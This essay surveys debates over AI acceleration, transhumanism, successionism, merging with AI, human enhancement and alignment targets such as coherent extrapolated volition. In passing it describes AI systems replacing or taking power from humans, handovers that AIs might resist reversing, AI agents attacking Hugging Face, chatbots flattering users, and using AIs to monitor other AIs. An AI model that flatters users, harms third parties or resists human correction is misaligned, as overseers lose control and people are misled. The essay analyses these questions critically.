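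A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, thinks the main difference between the two sides is whether they believe that markets are "inherently aligning". Markets do give AI companies some reason to build aligned systems, because customers want products that are useful and do as they are told. But a company serves its customers because they can take their money elsewhere and the law stops it from taking the money by force. A system powerful enough to take what it wanted wouldn't need customers. Even today's systems have victims who aren't their customers, such as Hugging Face, which was attacked by OpenAI agents.

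Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", by a ratio of fifty to one. This is a fair point about the benefits, but other people may also bear most of the harm. Suppose a product brings society $100 billion of benefits and $150 billion of expected harm. If its maker keeps $2 billion of the benefits and pays for $1 billion of the harm, it can expect a profit of $1 billion, while society as a whole can expect a net loss of $50 billion.

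### Delay as murder

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The calculated death toll from delay is certainly large if superintelligence would cure ageing. But murder is the wrong word, because a person who votes for slower development doesn't kill anyone; they fail to bring about a cure that might not have arrived. Calling that murder would also make it murder to fund a video game instead of a vaccine.

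That standard would be awkward for Verdon too. In a post that Mother Jones quotes, he wrote as Beff Jezos that charitable giving was "a waste" because a charity isn't "a self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation", and he recommended investing in start-ups instead. Anyone who bases the case for speed on lives saved has to compare how many lives each would save, though some start-ups may well save more than some charities.

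If it is murder to hold back an AI that would have saved people, it must be at least as bad to release one that kills them. Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and "wartime friendly fire" among the causes of death that AI could fix. Fixing at least the crashes and friendly fire probably doesn't require a superintelligence, so his charge against "any deceleration" is far too broad. Anyone who wants to slow AI should still count the people who will die during the delay, as More has long insisted without accusing anybody of murder.

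### Who gains power

Accelerationists fear what governments would do with the power to restrain AI. *Make Yourself Human Again* (Palladium, 2023), which is critical of the movement, describes its aim as advancing AGI by any means necessary while preventing any one party or government from controlling the process. The fear is reasonable, because officials who license AI developers decide who may build a very valuable technology, and large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor. Buterin's d/acc also addresses this fear, but without abandoning restraint.

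But competition can also concentrate power. In the example of Fisher's theorem, the more fertile type grows from half the population to three-quarters in one generation and to nine-tenths in two. Selection reduces the variation it depends on. If AI helps its owners build better AI, an early lead could grow similarly. Andreessen says that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", but this is least plausible when each success makes the next one easier. A government might then have to enforce rules against the winner to keep many competitors in the field.

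Opponents of state control also seek power over the state. Mind Matters (2026), commenting on an essay by Lê, says that Andreessen was one of several influential people in Silicon Valley who moved to the Republicans because Democrats were trying to dictate terms to the industry. An encyclopedia article, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, cites a *New York Times* report that he moved because of President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires. In August 2025 his firm helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. This is legal, and campaigners for regulation also lobby. But when one investment firm can spend on that scale, it is hard to argue that regulation would concentrate power and that leaving AI unregulated would disperse it.

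### Whether anyone can stop it

If AI is unstoppable, there is little point in discussing whether to stop it. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" and that controlling a civilisation from the top is practically impossible. Yet they also complain that too much regulation slows progress and want people to help speed it up, neither of which would make sense if people had no influence.

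Even if AGI is bound to arrive and people can change only the date, as accelerationists could consistently argue, the date matters a great deal. It affects how much safety research comes first, who builds the system and who is still alive to benefit. Doctors treat patients even though everyone eventually dies, and transhumanists, who want to extend life, should be especially willing to accept that postponing something inevitable can be worthwhile.

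Andreessen supplies a good counterexample to the physics argument. In 1973, President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by 2000. The country built little more than a tenth of that number. Andreessen blames "bad ideas that effectively outlawed fission", though cost was another reason. Nuclear fission is one of the most concentrated sources of free energy that people have found, so by the physics argument it should have been very hard to resist. Yet Americans were able to largely hold back from it for half a century, though perhaps foolishly, as Andreessen believes.

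Software can be copied quickly and cheaply, unlike a large and expensive nuclear power station, and rival countries and companies each have a reason to go ahead with AI if they expect the others to. This is the strongest argument that AI development is inevitable, but it depends on politics and engineering. Better means of verification could weaken it, and cheaper computers could strengthen it. Belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling, because if every laboratory believes that the others will never stop, none of them will stop, even if they would all prefer to.

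In *Philosophies of Transhumanism*, Vita-More recommends studying "plausible trajectories rather than fixed outcomes", without panic or "unexamined enthusiasm". This approach lets her ask which trajectories people should want.

### What transhumanists want from acceleration

More published an essay on e/acc on 29 October 2024 and summarised it a few days later in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. He argues that the movement has unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism and that its supporters misdescribe how their view differs from transhumanism. He also criticises the advice to follow the will of the universe. Even so, he concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong".

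Beff Jezos and bayeslord draw that contrast by saying that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This is a strange contrast, since many transhumanists hope to copy their minds into computers. More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, repeats an early definition in which transhumanists already seek the "continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form. Verdon said in the conversation with Andreessen that he used to have a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent".

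The two camps differ more clearly in whom they think growth is for. More's definition adds that "life-promoting principles and values" should guide the process. He and the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco remain committed to "morphological freedom", the freedom to change one's own body or leave it alone, according to Prisco's newsletter, Turing Church. On this view, technology is good because of what it does for individuals who choose it. Beff Jezos and bayeslord want to promote the growth of civilisation itself, which they regard as an organism containing "meta-organisms" such as companies and states.

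Suppose brain implants made office workers twice as productive, but most workers hated having them. If employers hired only people with implants, the economy would grow and hardly anyone would feel free to refuse. Someone who valued overall growth could welcome this, but a believer in morphological freedom should object, though a libertarian such as Prisco might find it hard to say what anyone should do about it, since no one has used force.

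The British philosopher Nick Land, whose work inspired both e/acc and Andreessen, went much further in putting the system's interests first. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes him as having "no interest in human liberation", only in "liberation of the means of production". Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine "works for us". That claim puts Andreessen closer to More than to Land. It also weakens his case for unconditional speed, because people who want a machine to work for them need to be able to check whether it does and stop it if it doesn't.

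Transhumanists have a particular reason to reject the will of the universe as a moral guide. Natural selection has done little to prevent ageing, so a movement that took its aims from nature would have no grounds to object to people dying at eighty.

They agree with accelerationists about a good deal else. London Futurists describe More as wary of attempts to regulate technologies that could enhance people. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, Prisco writes that he looked for reasons not to call himself an accelerationist and found none. He thinks e/acc covers everything that people used to discuss on the extropian mailing lists, from nanotechnology to settling space. He describes himself as a radical libertarian at heart but more moderate in practice. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* likewise describes accelerationists'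 and effective altruists' visions of the future as almost identical. People who share a vision of the future can still disagree about whether they would survive rushing toward it.

More's own version, longevity accelerationism or "long/acc", starts from the importance of extending life, so speed is only a means to that end. A consistent follower would speed up the development of anti-ageing drugs but delay general AI whenever waiting would lengthen people's lives on average, as it does in many of the cases Bostrom models.

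## Deciding whether AI may replace or merge with humans

Because More hopes AI will help people live longer, a future in which machines flourished and all humans were dead would be a disaster by his standards. A few prominent people in AI would call that future a success if the machines were good enough. Others hope to merge with the machines, or to make humans much smarter before anyone builds a superintelligence.

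### AI as humanity's heir

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that people pass on a culture as well as genes, and that robots could inherit the culture. He expected humans to live off the robots' work for a time and then fade away like elderly parents. The reporter who covered the January 2026 debate for Mindplex still uses his phrase, calling AIs "our mind children", and thinks we should get used to treating them as part of humanity.

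The economist Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. People in 1500 would find many of our values shocking, and our biological descendants will probably hold values that would shock us. AIs learn from human culture, so Hanson counts them as descendants too, and asks why we should hold them to a stricter standard than we apply to our great-grandchildren.

This is a good reason not to insist that the future share our opinions. But our great-grandchildren will still feel pain, hunger and affection, because they will have bodies much like ours, while AIs may feel none of these. Values have also usually changed while several generations were alive to argue about them, whereas AIs could replace us within a few years. That replacement could involve killing people, which the succession of human generations normally doesn't.

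The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that the argument over whether machines should succeed humans would end in a war that killed billions. The Lifeboat Foundation credits him with the idea of this "Artilect War", named after the godlike machines, or artificial intellects, that people would fight over. Those he called Cosmists would feel a duty to build artilects, and the Terrans would go to war to prevent it. A third group, the Cyborgists, would try to become artilects by adding machinery to their bodies, but he thought the Terrans would come to fear them just as much.

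*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) raises a similar possibility, though Torres advocates only debate and persuasion. Torres writes that about 8.3 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want AI to take over, which is rhetoric rather than a survey result. Still, only 5 per cent of Americans in the Bryson Gillette poll wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and being replaced by it is surely less popular.

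Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks succession is coming whether people want it or not. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument in September 2025:

1. Nobody speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
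4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by AI. His first premise, that the world has no consensus on how it should be run, is weaker than it looks, because countries that agree on little else have still agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air and to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. His fourth premise, that the most intelligent beings gain power over time, also has exceptions, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Sutton remarks that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs.

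Sutton also wants people to feel proud. He sees the universe passing through four stages, from dust to stars to life to designed beings. He thinks designed minds are an advance because we will understand how they work, whereas parents make children without understanding them. But engineers can only partly interpret the AI systems they train, so in this respect today's systems are more like children than like the designed minds Sutton describes.

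Sutton says it is up to us whether to regard AIs as our offspring. Patel accepted the four steps but answered that kinship is little comfort, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. When Sutton said the present world is bad enough to make him open to change, Patel replied that a Russian who was right to want the tsar gone would still have had reason to ask what the Bolsheviks were planning. He suggested raising AIs as people raise children, making some effort to ensure they are honest and unwilling to do harm, but not dictating their careers.

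Sutton agreed that any change should be voluntary, but he may not have noticed how much he was conceding. If people can't agree on how to run the world, they won't all agree to give it up, so a voluntary succession could cover only those who chose it for themselves.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella is more selective about what should succeed humans. He held a symposium called "Worthy Successor," according to an extract from a *Wired* report on the Center for Genetics and Society website. He thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide "the future path of life itself." This high standard would exclude a machine that merely made paperclips. But a sufficiently persuasive machine could meet it by changing what people prefer, and people would also have to judge a wisdom that by definition exceeds their own.

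Elon Musk may have joined this camp. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Torres reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. That is the natural reading, though he didn't write that people should disappear.

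*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist views appeal to people because it is painful to think about building something that might kill everyone, and the pain goes away if they see the result as heroic or inevitable instead of catastrophic. This is psychologically plausible, especially for people who work on AI all day. But it doesn't show that successionists are wrong, because a comforting belief can be true.

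### Whether happier beings should inherit the future

The moral argument for succession doesn't depend on succession being inevitable. Torres, now one of the fiercest critics of these ideas, set it out in *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* (2014). The paper argues that human lives are valuable because we can be happy and do things we find worthwhile, but our capacity for this is limited, just as a dog can't wonder at the night sky. A superintelligence might exceed us in happiness as much as we exceed a guinea pig. If extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents good lives in the future, then failing to create such a being would be terrible for the same reason.

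Torres then extended the argument to a single superintelligence that could feel more happiness than all humans combined, and that was made happy by torturing and killing people. A utilitarian who wanted as much happiness as possible would have to let it do so. Torres compared this to building a house without asking the worms and squirrels on the site.

Robert Nozick used a similar case against utilitarianism in 1974. His "utility monster" gets so much more pleasure than other people do that utilitarianism would require them to sacrifice themselves to it. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the theory. A man who enjoys life ten times as much as his neighbour has no right to the neighbour's kidneys, and it is hard to see why an AI with the same advantage would have such a right. The house-building comparison could equally well persuade someone to treat squirrels better.

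On the person-affecting view, the argument fails even earlier, because a superintelligence that nobody builds can't lose anything, while the people it would replace could lose everything. The argument requires a strict version of the impersonal view.

Even then, it gives little reason to kill anyone. The Virgo Supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, so leaving humans the Sun would deny the machines one star in ten trillion. A strict total utilitarian would want that star for the happier beings too, but anyone who gave even slight weight to the rights of existing people would leave it to humans. Successionists could therefore achieve most of what they hope for in the rest of the universe while humans stay where they are.

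Nobody knows whether AIs that replaced humans would feel anything. Bostrom has imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with no one to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 per cent chance that AIs are conscious, and that a future full of conscious AIs would be worth 1,000 times as much as a human one. Replacing humans then has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, against 1 for keeping them. Someone who decided by expected value alone would choose replacement, despite a 99 per cent chance of leaving the universe empty of experience.

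But if people first found out whether AIs were conscious, and stepped aside only if they were, the expected value would be 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99. A century of research would take up about one ten-millionth of a future lasting a billion years. So even a utilitarian who would give way to happier beings should want to wait, provided research can answer the question and humanity would survive the wait. The same reasoning applies to doubts about what the heirs would value, because people who wait can still step aside later, whereas nobody can reverse a bad succession.

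Successionists sometimes accuse their opponents of speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of this when Musk was defending humanity, about ten years before Musk's "bootloader" post. The charge is fair against someone who thinks a machine's suffering wouldn't matter because it was a machine's. It doesn't apply to someone who thinks that AIs' suffering would count as much as ours, but that AIs would have no more right to kill us than a race of cleverer humans would.

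The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in "The Human Prejudice" and defended a degree of loyalty to one's own kind. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who decide that the world would be better without us, and thought a human inclined to agree should ask which side he was on. This position is harder to defend, because people have often used loyalty to their own kind to excuse cruelty to others. Opponents of succession don't need it, though, since the ordinary right not to be killed is enough to support their case.

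### Istvan and Goertzel on creating superiors

Zoltan Istvan is a transhumanist who changed his mind about this. He wrote *The Transhumanist Wager*, a novel about a man who will do anything not to die, and later ran for president for the Transhumanist Party. In Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman* (2018), he recalled taking a Transhumanist Bill of Rights to the US Capitol. The bill covered "sentient artificial intelligences" as well as people.

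By 2025 he was telling BeInCrypto, in *California Governor Candidate Warns about AI's Critical Threat to Humanity*, that politicians weren't worried enough about AI. He gave his reasons early the next year in an interview with Shapira, *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*. He had long written optimistically about AI, but while studying at Oxford, partly under Bostrom, he came to think that it could just as easily turn out badly. He now puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 50 per cent, probably within a decade.

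At Faggella's symposium, Istvan met at least four people who were building bunkers or buying islands, and he was depressed for two weeks afterwards. When other guests said they had an evolutionary or moral duty to create a superintelligence, he replied that his own code was that he, his family and the people around him should live indefinitely. He would try to stop superintelligence until people could merge with it or control it.

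His reasons are weaker than his conclusion. He arrives at 50 per cent because he thinks nobody can know which way things will go, but he also says that AI might leave us behind like an anthill in a garden. An even split between AI killing us, ignoring us and helping us would give each outcome a third. He also expects AI to treat humans as a threat because all living things prey on one another, but predators got their instincts from natural selection, and an AI needn't share them. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument for his worry, which is that almost any goal gives a system a use for more resources.

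He still supports the rights he proposed for sentient AIs. That is consistent with choosing not to create them, just as a couple can believe that every child has rights and still decide not to have one.

Ben Goertzel, also from the transhumanist movement, takes the opposite view. In Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he argues for building AGI sooner and spreading control of it widely, and he is optimistic that superintelligence will benefit humanity. He and de Garis debated whether a superintelligence would treat people with indifference or compassion in a discussion posted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Spreading control would make it harder for one company to rule the world, but it wouldn't make the systems compassionate.

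Istvan calls superintelligence "wonderful" and doesn't object in principle to a mind better than his own. He and Goertzel mainly disagree about how such a mind would treat us, though Istvan also thinks that even a 50% chance of a good outcome wouldn't justify the risk. As a candidate, he told Shapira, he rarely mentions superintelligence to voters because the topic loses votes. He also told Shapira that he wants both to beat China in the AI race and to make a treaty with it.

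### Handing over control by degrees

People could lose control of the future without anyone choosing a successor. Late in 2026, this worry got a name, "handoverism", meaning a plan to let AIs take charge. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes an Axios report that many people at Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Obsolete replies that the first question in such a process would be whether to build the technology at all.

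Meta's Alexandr Wang has also rejected a "handover" of society, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. It is harder to decide what to do instead. Zvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor other AIs and keep ahead of the dangerous ones. Barak admits that this won't happen on the present path. Zvi thinks every plan for dealing with superintelligence, except not building it, amounts to a handover or something worse.

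That may be too bleak, because people can delegate a decision and keep the power to take it back, as parliaments do when they let central banks set interest rates. A handover becomes a succession when people can no longer reverse it, which could happen because the AIs resist or because nobody remembers how to do the work. Competition pushes people in that direction, since a company that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for its managers to decide.

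The problem remains even if AI development slows. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Torres, the plan still ends with people willingly giving power to "virtuous" AIs. Alexander, who helped to publicise it, has written that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Someone can therefore want a long delay in order to get the handover right.

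### Merging with AI

Those who favour merging with AI hope to avoid being replaced by it. Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that tiny devices in the brain would connect it to computers outside the body in the 2030s, and that people would multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. On this view, AI would become part of us rather than a rival. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly for this reason. He has argued that a person with a phone is already a cyborg, limited by how slowly thumbs can type.

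Sam Altman thought in 2016 that humans and AI would come into conflict unless they merged: "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us." Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* also quotes his 2017 essay "The Merge", in which he guessed that humans would either merge with digital intelligence or serve as its "biological bootloader" and fade away. He wrote that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. His argument assumes that humans and AIs would be two species competing to dominate. But people could choose not to build such AIs or, if alignment works, could build ones that don't try to dominate.

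The bandwidth limit may also be in the brain rather than in how fast people can type. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human thought and action run at about ten bits a second, roughly the rate of a good typist. If so, the extra capacity of a faster connection to a computer would mostly go unused. Implants can still greatly help people who are paralysed, but that benefit doesn't depend on keeping up with a superintelligence.

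A larger difficulty is that the machine would do nearly all the thinking in a mind that, by Kurzweil's figure, is a million times more capable than a brain. A person may feel that she has become far cleverer if the machine shares her aims, but otherwise she has given a hostile system direct access to her brain. People would therefore need to solve alignment before they could merge safely, so merging can't be a substitute for solving it.

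Mindplex reports that merging with AI came up in the January debate as a possible safer path, and that Yudkowsky remained sceptical. He favours smarter humans and whole brain emulation, neither of which requires attaching a person to an AI that nobody understands. Of the other speakers, Vita-More comes closest to supporting a merger with her "cognitive co-evolution", while Sandberg prefers brain emulation, which would start with a human mind.

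Truthdig objects that Altman's good outcome would still be the extinction of our species. How bad that would be depends on how the species ended. If everyone alive gradually and willingly became digital and survived the change, the species would end without anyone dying, and on a person-affecting view, there would be nothing to regret. But a scan that copied a brain and destroyed the original might kill the person and create someone else with her memories. And if Pearce is right that digital computers can't be conscious, everyone could die this way while their unconscious copies kept saying the procedure had worked.

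### Making better humans first

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt work on superintelligence and enhance human intelligence in the meantime. They hope enhancement will produce researchers clever enough to see in advance when an alignment plan won't work, since people can't count on a second try. Those who prefer cleverer humans to cleverer machines usually argue that humans start out with human feelings.

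Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, accuses the two of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind AI safety. But Yudkowsky has argued for that agenda publicly for years. The worry about eugenics has more merit if the agenda involves choosing embryos. Parents would choose freely, but adults who selected a child to save the world would be giving her a job before she was born, and she might want to do something else.

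Choosing embryos for intelligence would probably bring modest gains. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014) supposed that genetic tests could one day detect differences among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it would add about 11.5 points. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain from the tests then available at about 2.5 points. Neither gain would produce a new kind of mind. Selecting over several generations might do more, if scientists learned to do it in the laboratory.

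The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think improving people's morals should come before improving their intelligence. They argued in 2008, and again in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that harming people is easier than helping them and that technology keeps increasing the number of people a few others could kill. Human morality evolved in small groups and makes us care mostly about the people near us and the near future. More intelligent people with the same morals might therefore be more dangerous, and enhanced researchers might build superintelligence sooner instead of making it safe. Persson and Savulescu want research into drugs or other treatments that would make people more altruistic and fair.

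The difficulty with such treatments is that so many people would have to take them. Suppose that a billion people could make a deadly pathogen and that one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, wanted to. A treatment that changed the minds of half of those people would still leave 500. Persson and Savulescu suggested that a safe treatment should be compulsory, because those who most need it are least likely to volunteer. The philosopher John Harris objected that people who couldn't choose wrongly would lose an important freedom.

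Malice isn't the main problem in frontier AI development, so moral enhancement might not help, even though far fewer people would need to be enhanced. If the founders of the leading companies joined the race to keep the world safe, as Häggström describes, a stronger desire to help humanity might have made them hurry more.

Whole brain emulation would copy the whole person, including their morals. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, gives his reasons for and against developing it before AI. An emulation might behave more predictably than an AI, at least until someone modified it. It might also inherit human values, though humans are often not very nice, and a copy good enough to do paid work might not be accurate enough to preserve those values. The transition might also be slower and easier to control. However, before anyone completed an emulation,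 the research might teach people how to build brain-like AI, which Bostrom thought would probably be bad.

If emulations came first, the world might also have to survive two dangerous transitions, because emulations could go on to build AI. If building AI directly has a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and the move to emulations has a 10 per cent chance, emulation first is safer only if it cuts the later risk from AI to below about 22 per cent (1 − 0.7/0.9). It might well do so, since emulations could think faster than we do and the gap between them and the new AI would be smaller. Bostrom thought that emulation would probably make the first transition safer but was unsure whether it would reduce the total risk.

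### Whether there is time

A baby conceived in 2027 and chosen through embryo selection would be 12 in 2040, when the AI Futures Project would allow superintelligence, and 22 in 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI. She might start useful research a few years after that. Istvan says that nobody he asked at Faggella's symposium expected superintelligence to take longer than three to five years. On that forecast, it would arrive by the time she is in nursery school.

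Brain emulation looks further off. Scientists published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and of a fruit fly's roughly 140,000 in 2024, so the largest complete map doubled in size about every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would take about 19 more doublings, or until the early 2100s at the same rate. This extrapolation from two points is crude, and AI could speed up the mapping enormously. But emulation requires more than a map, and researchers still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

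Drugs or gene therapies that made adults smarter would work much faster, but nobody has one that raises intelligence nearly as much as Yudkowsky and Soares think is needed, and testing one for safety would take years. Enhancement is therefore more something to pursue during a long halt in AI development than a replacement for one.

Whether such a halt is worthwhile depends on whose interests count. In Bostrom's model, with a 50 per cent starting risk and 5 per cent safety progress a year, people who care only about those now alive should launch AI after about nine years, when the selected child would still be in primary school. Someone who also gives substantial weight to later generations could easily justify waiting until the child has grown up.

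### The humanist and religious objections

Humanist critics think all these plans misunderstand what is worth keeping. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview with Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore complained that technology magnates talk casually about severing our ties to one another, to our communities and to the planet. This is a strong objection to replacing humanity, which would end all those ties, and to uploading people to live alone in simulations. It is a weaker objection to extending lives, because death also severs ties.

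The writer Sigal Samuel told the podcaster Sean Illing that successionism borrows old religious ideas about salvation and transcendence, and that AI is a dangerous thing to worship. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't refute successionism, and many humanist ideals also have religious roots. Worshipping AI is dangerous because people who revere a machine are less likely to check whether it is behaving well.

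Other critics blame materialism. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) links Nick Land's vision of AI extinguishing humanity to the beliefs that living things are just elaborate machines and that death ends everything. Istvan is a counterexample, because he doesn't believe in an afterlife and gives that as his reason for wanting to stay alive.

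The Catholic Church has a more developed position. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, with a body, relationships and an openness to truth and to God. It describes AI as a product of that intelligence, not another form of it, and says that putting AI in God's place would be idolatry. On this view, a machine could not inherit humanity's place. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that AI's challenge to human dignity, justice and labour was one reason he had chosen his name, after Leo XIII, who wrote about workers in the industrial revolution.

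The Church also objects to the other routes. In *Dignitas Personae* (2008), the Vatican rejected embryo selection and genetic enhancement, partly because they encourage people to value some human beings above others. Merging with AI in a way that treated the body as replaceable hardware would conflict with the Church's view that the body is part of the person. Religious people don't all agree, as the existence of a Mormon Transhumanist Association suggests.

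Someone who doesn't believe in God can still learn from the claim in *Antiqua et nova* that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or mental abilities. If it did, a brilliant person would matter more than someone with a severe learning disability, and a superintelligence would matter more than either. Most people reject the first conclusion. If they are right, a machine's greater abilities don't give it a stronger claim to the future than humans have. This doesn't count against making people cleverer, as long as nobody thinks cleverer people are worth more.

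Humanists needn't oppose all AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence, but he spends a chapter proposing alternatives. He favours tools that people control over systems that combine great intelligence, broad ability and independence. Such tools could still help research on cancer and ageing, so a transhumanist who mainly wants a longer life might accept his terms, unless she expected the tools to arrive too late for her.

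## Setting the values and limits AI is built to

Even the tools that Aguirre prefers would need limits, because their owners could ask for something terrible. According to Stellar Moments, Sandberg said in the January 2026 debate that he had nearly made a bioweapon with a language model's help, though the account doesn't explain how far he got. If developers build systems that act on their own, somebody also has to decide what those systems should value, and at present the companies do. Wood (2025) argues in *The Oligarch Control Problem* that the few people who control near-AGI systems deserve as much attention as misaligned machines. Even if these people aren't wicked, he argues, fear of one another could make them put their own security ahead of everyone else's welfare.

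### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky made the most ambitious proposal while he was trying to design a friendly AI. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he warns against an AI that values "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas", such as socialism, libertarianism or making people happy. Programmers who gave a superintelligence ten good aims would lose everything they forgot to list. For instance, the AI might keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

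In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the machine should instead work out what people would want under better conditions. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Today's AI systems often do something similar, if More is right that they flatter their users and find support for whatever the users already think.

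Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humanity would want if people:

- knew more, as Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was;
- thought faster, and so noticed better ways to get what they wanted;
- were more the people they wished they were, so that a man who hates his neighbour but believes hatred never justifies killing would no longer want him dead;
- had grown up farther together, arguing with one another instead of each deciding alone.

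The machine would act only where the resulting wishes agreed. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. He wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our far wiser selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the machine should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it shouldn't fill our lives with them. Where it couldn't predict what people would decide, it should leave their options open.

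Yudkowsky intended CEV only as a starting point. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might favour some other system, or none, in which case the machine would replace itself or shut down. Within two days of writing the essay, he decided that his rules about agreement could make the programmers' early choices too hard to undo. He left the rules in and called the essay "already obsolete".

Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the future the AI predicted and answer only yes or no before it could act. Without a judge, a programming error could kill everyone. But a judge today could also reject a better future, just as an American from 1800 might have vetoed the year 2000 because it included interracial marriage.

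Goertzel objected that people are inconsistent, so there could be many ways to extrapolate what the same person would want and no clear way to choose among them, according to Alignment Forum's *Coherent Aggregated Volition*. That seems right about many choices, but not all. Nearly any wiser version of a person would object to an AI turning them into paperclips. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, the AI protects people from being turned into paperclips but lets them choose their own pizza toppings.

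Yudkowsky came to doubt that anyone could carry out the plan. The Arbital account advises against using coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for a first advanced AI, because even "know more" and "extrapolate" are hard to define, and developers would have to get everything right at the first attempt. If AGI is twenty years away or less, it recommends that they build a system for one limited task that removes the immediate danger, and agree on CEV as a later aim.

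In a note from 2023, he accepted a further objection from Thomas Cederborg. It concerns Bostrom's moral parliament, which is one possible way to combine people's extrapolated wishes. In the original version, delegates bargain in the knowledge that each has a random chance of becoming dictator if they can't agree. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that this would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, the expected value of failing to agree is

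0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1 per cent could therefore demand almost the whole future in return for leaving the others alone. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw isn't clever enough to carry out CEV, that this might include him, and that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try. This fits his present hope of making people cleverer first.

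### Settling for good enough

Sandberg asks for much less. He thinks that messy systems with unclear, changeable aims resemble human brains, and he would rely on his layers of imperfect safeguards to make them safe enough. People would then need to agree only on a few values that nearly everyone shares, such as not killing people, not deceiving them and accepting correction, rather than on a complete morality. *Position Paper* (2025) defends a similar standard, "bounded alignment", under which an AI's behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't the best possible. By this standard, people should expect no more of AGI than they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

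Developers can avoid Yudkowsky's complaint about bags of good ideas if they use a short list like this to set limits rather than aims. A system that aims to maximise happiness has a reason to remake the world, unlike one that books flights under a rule against lying to anyone.

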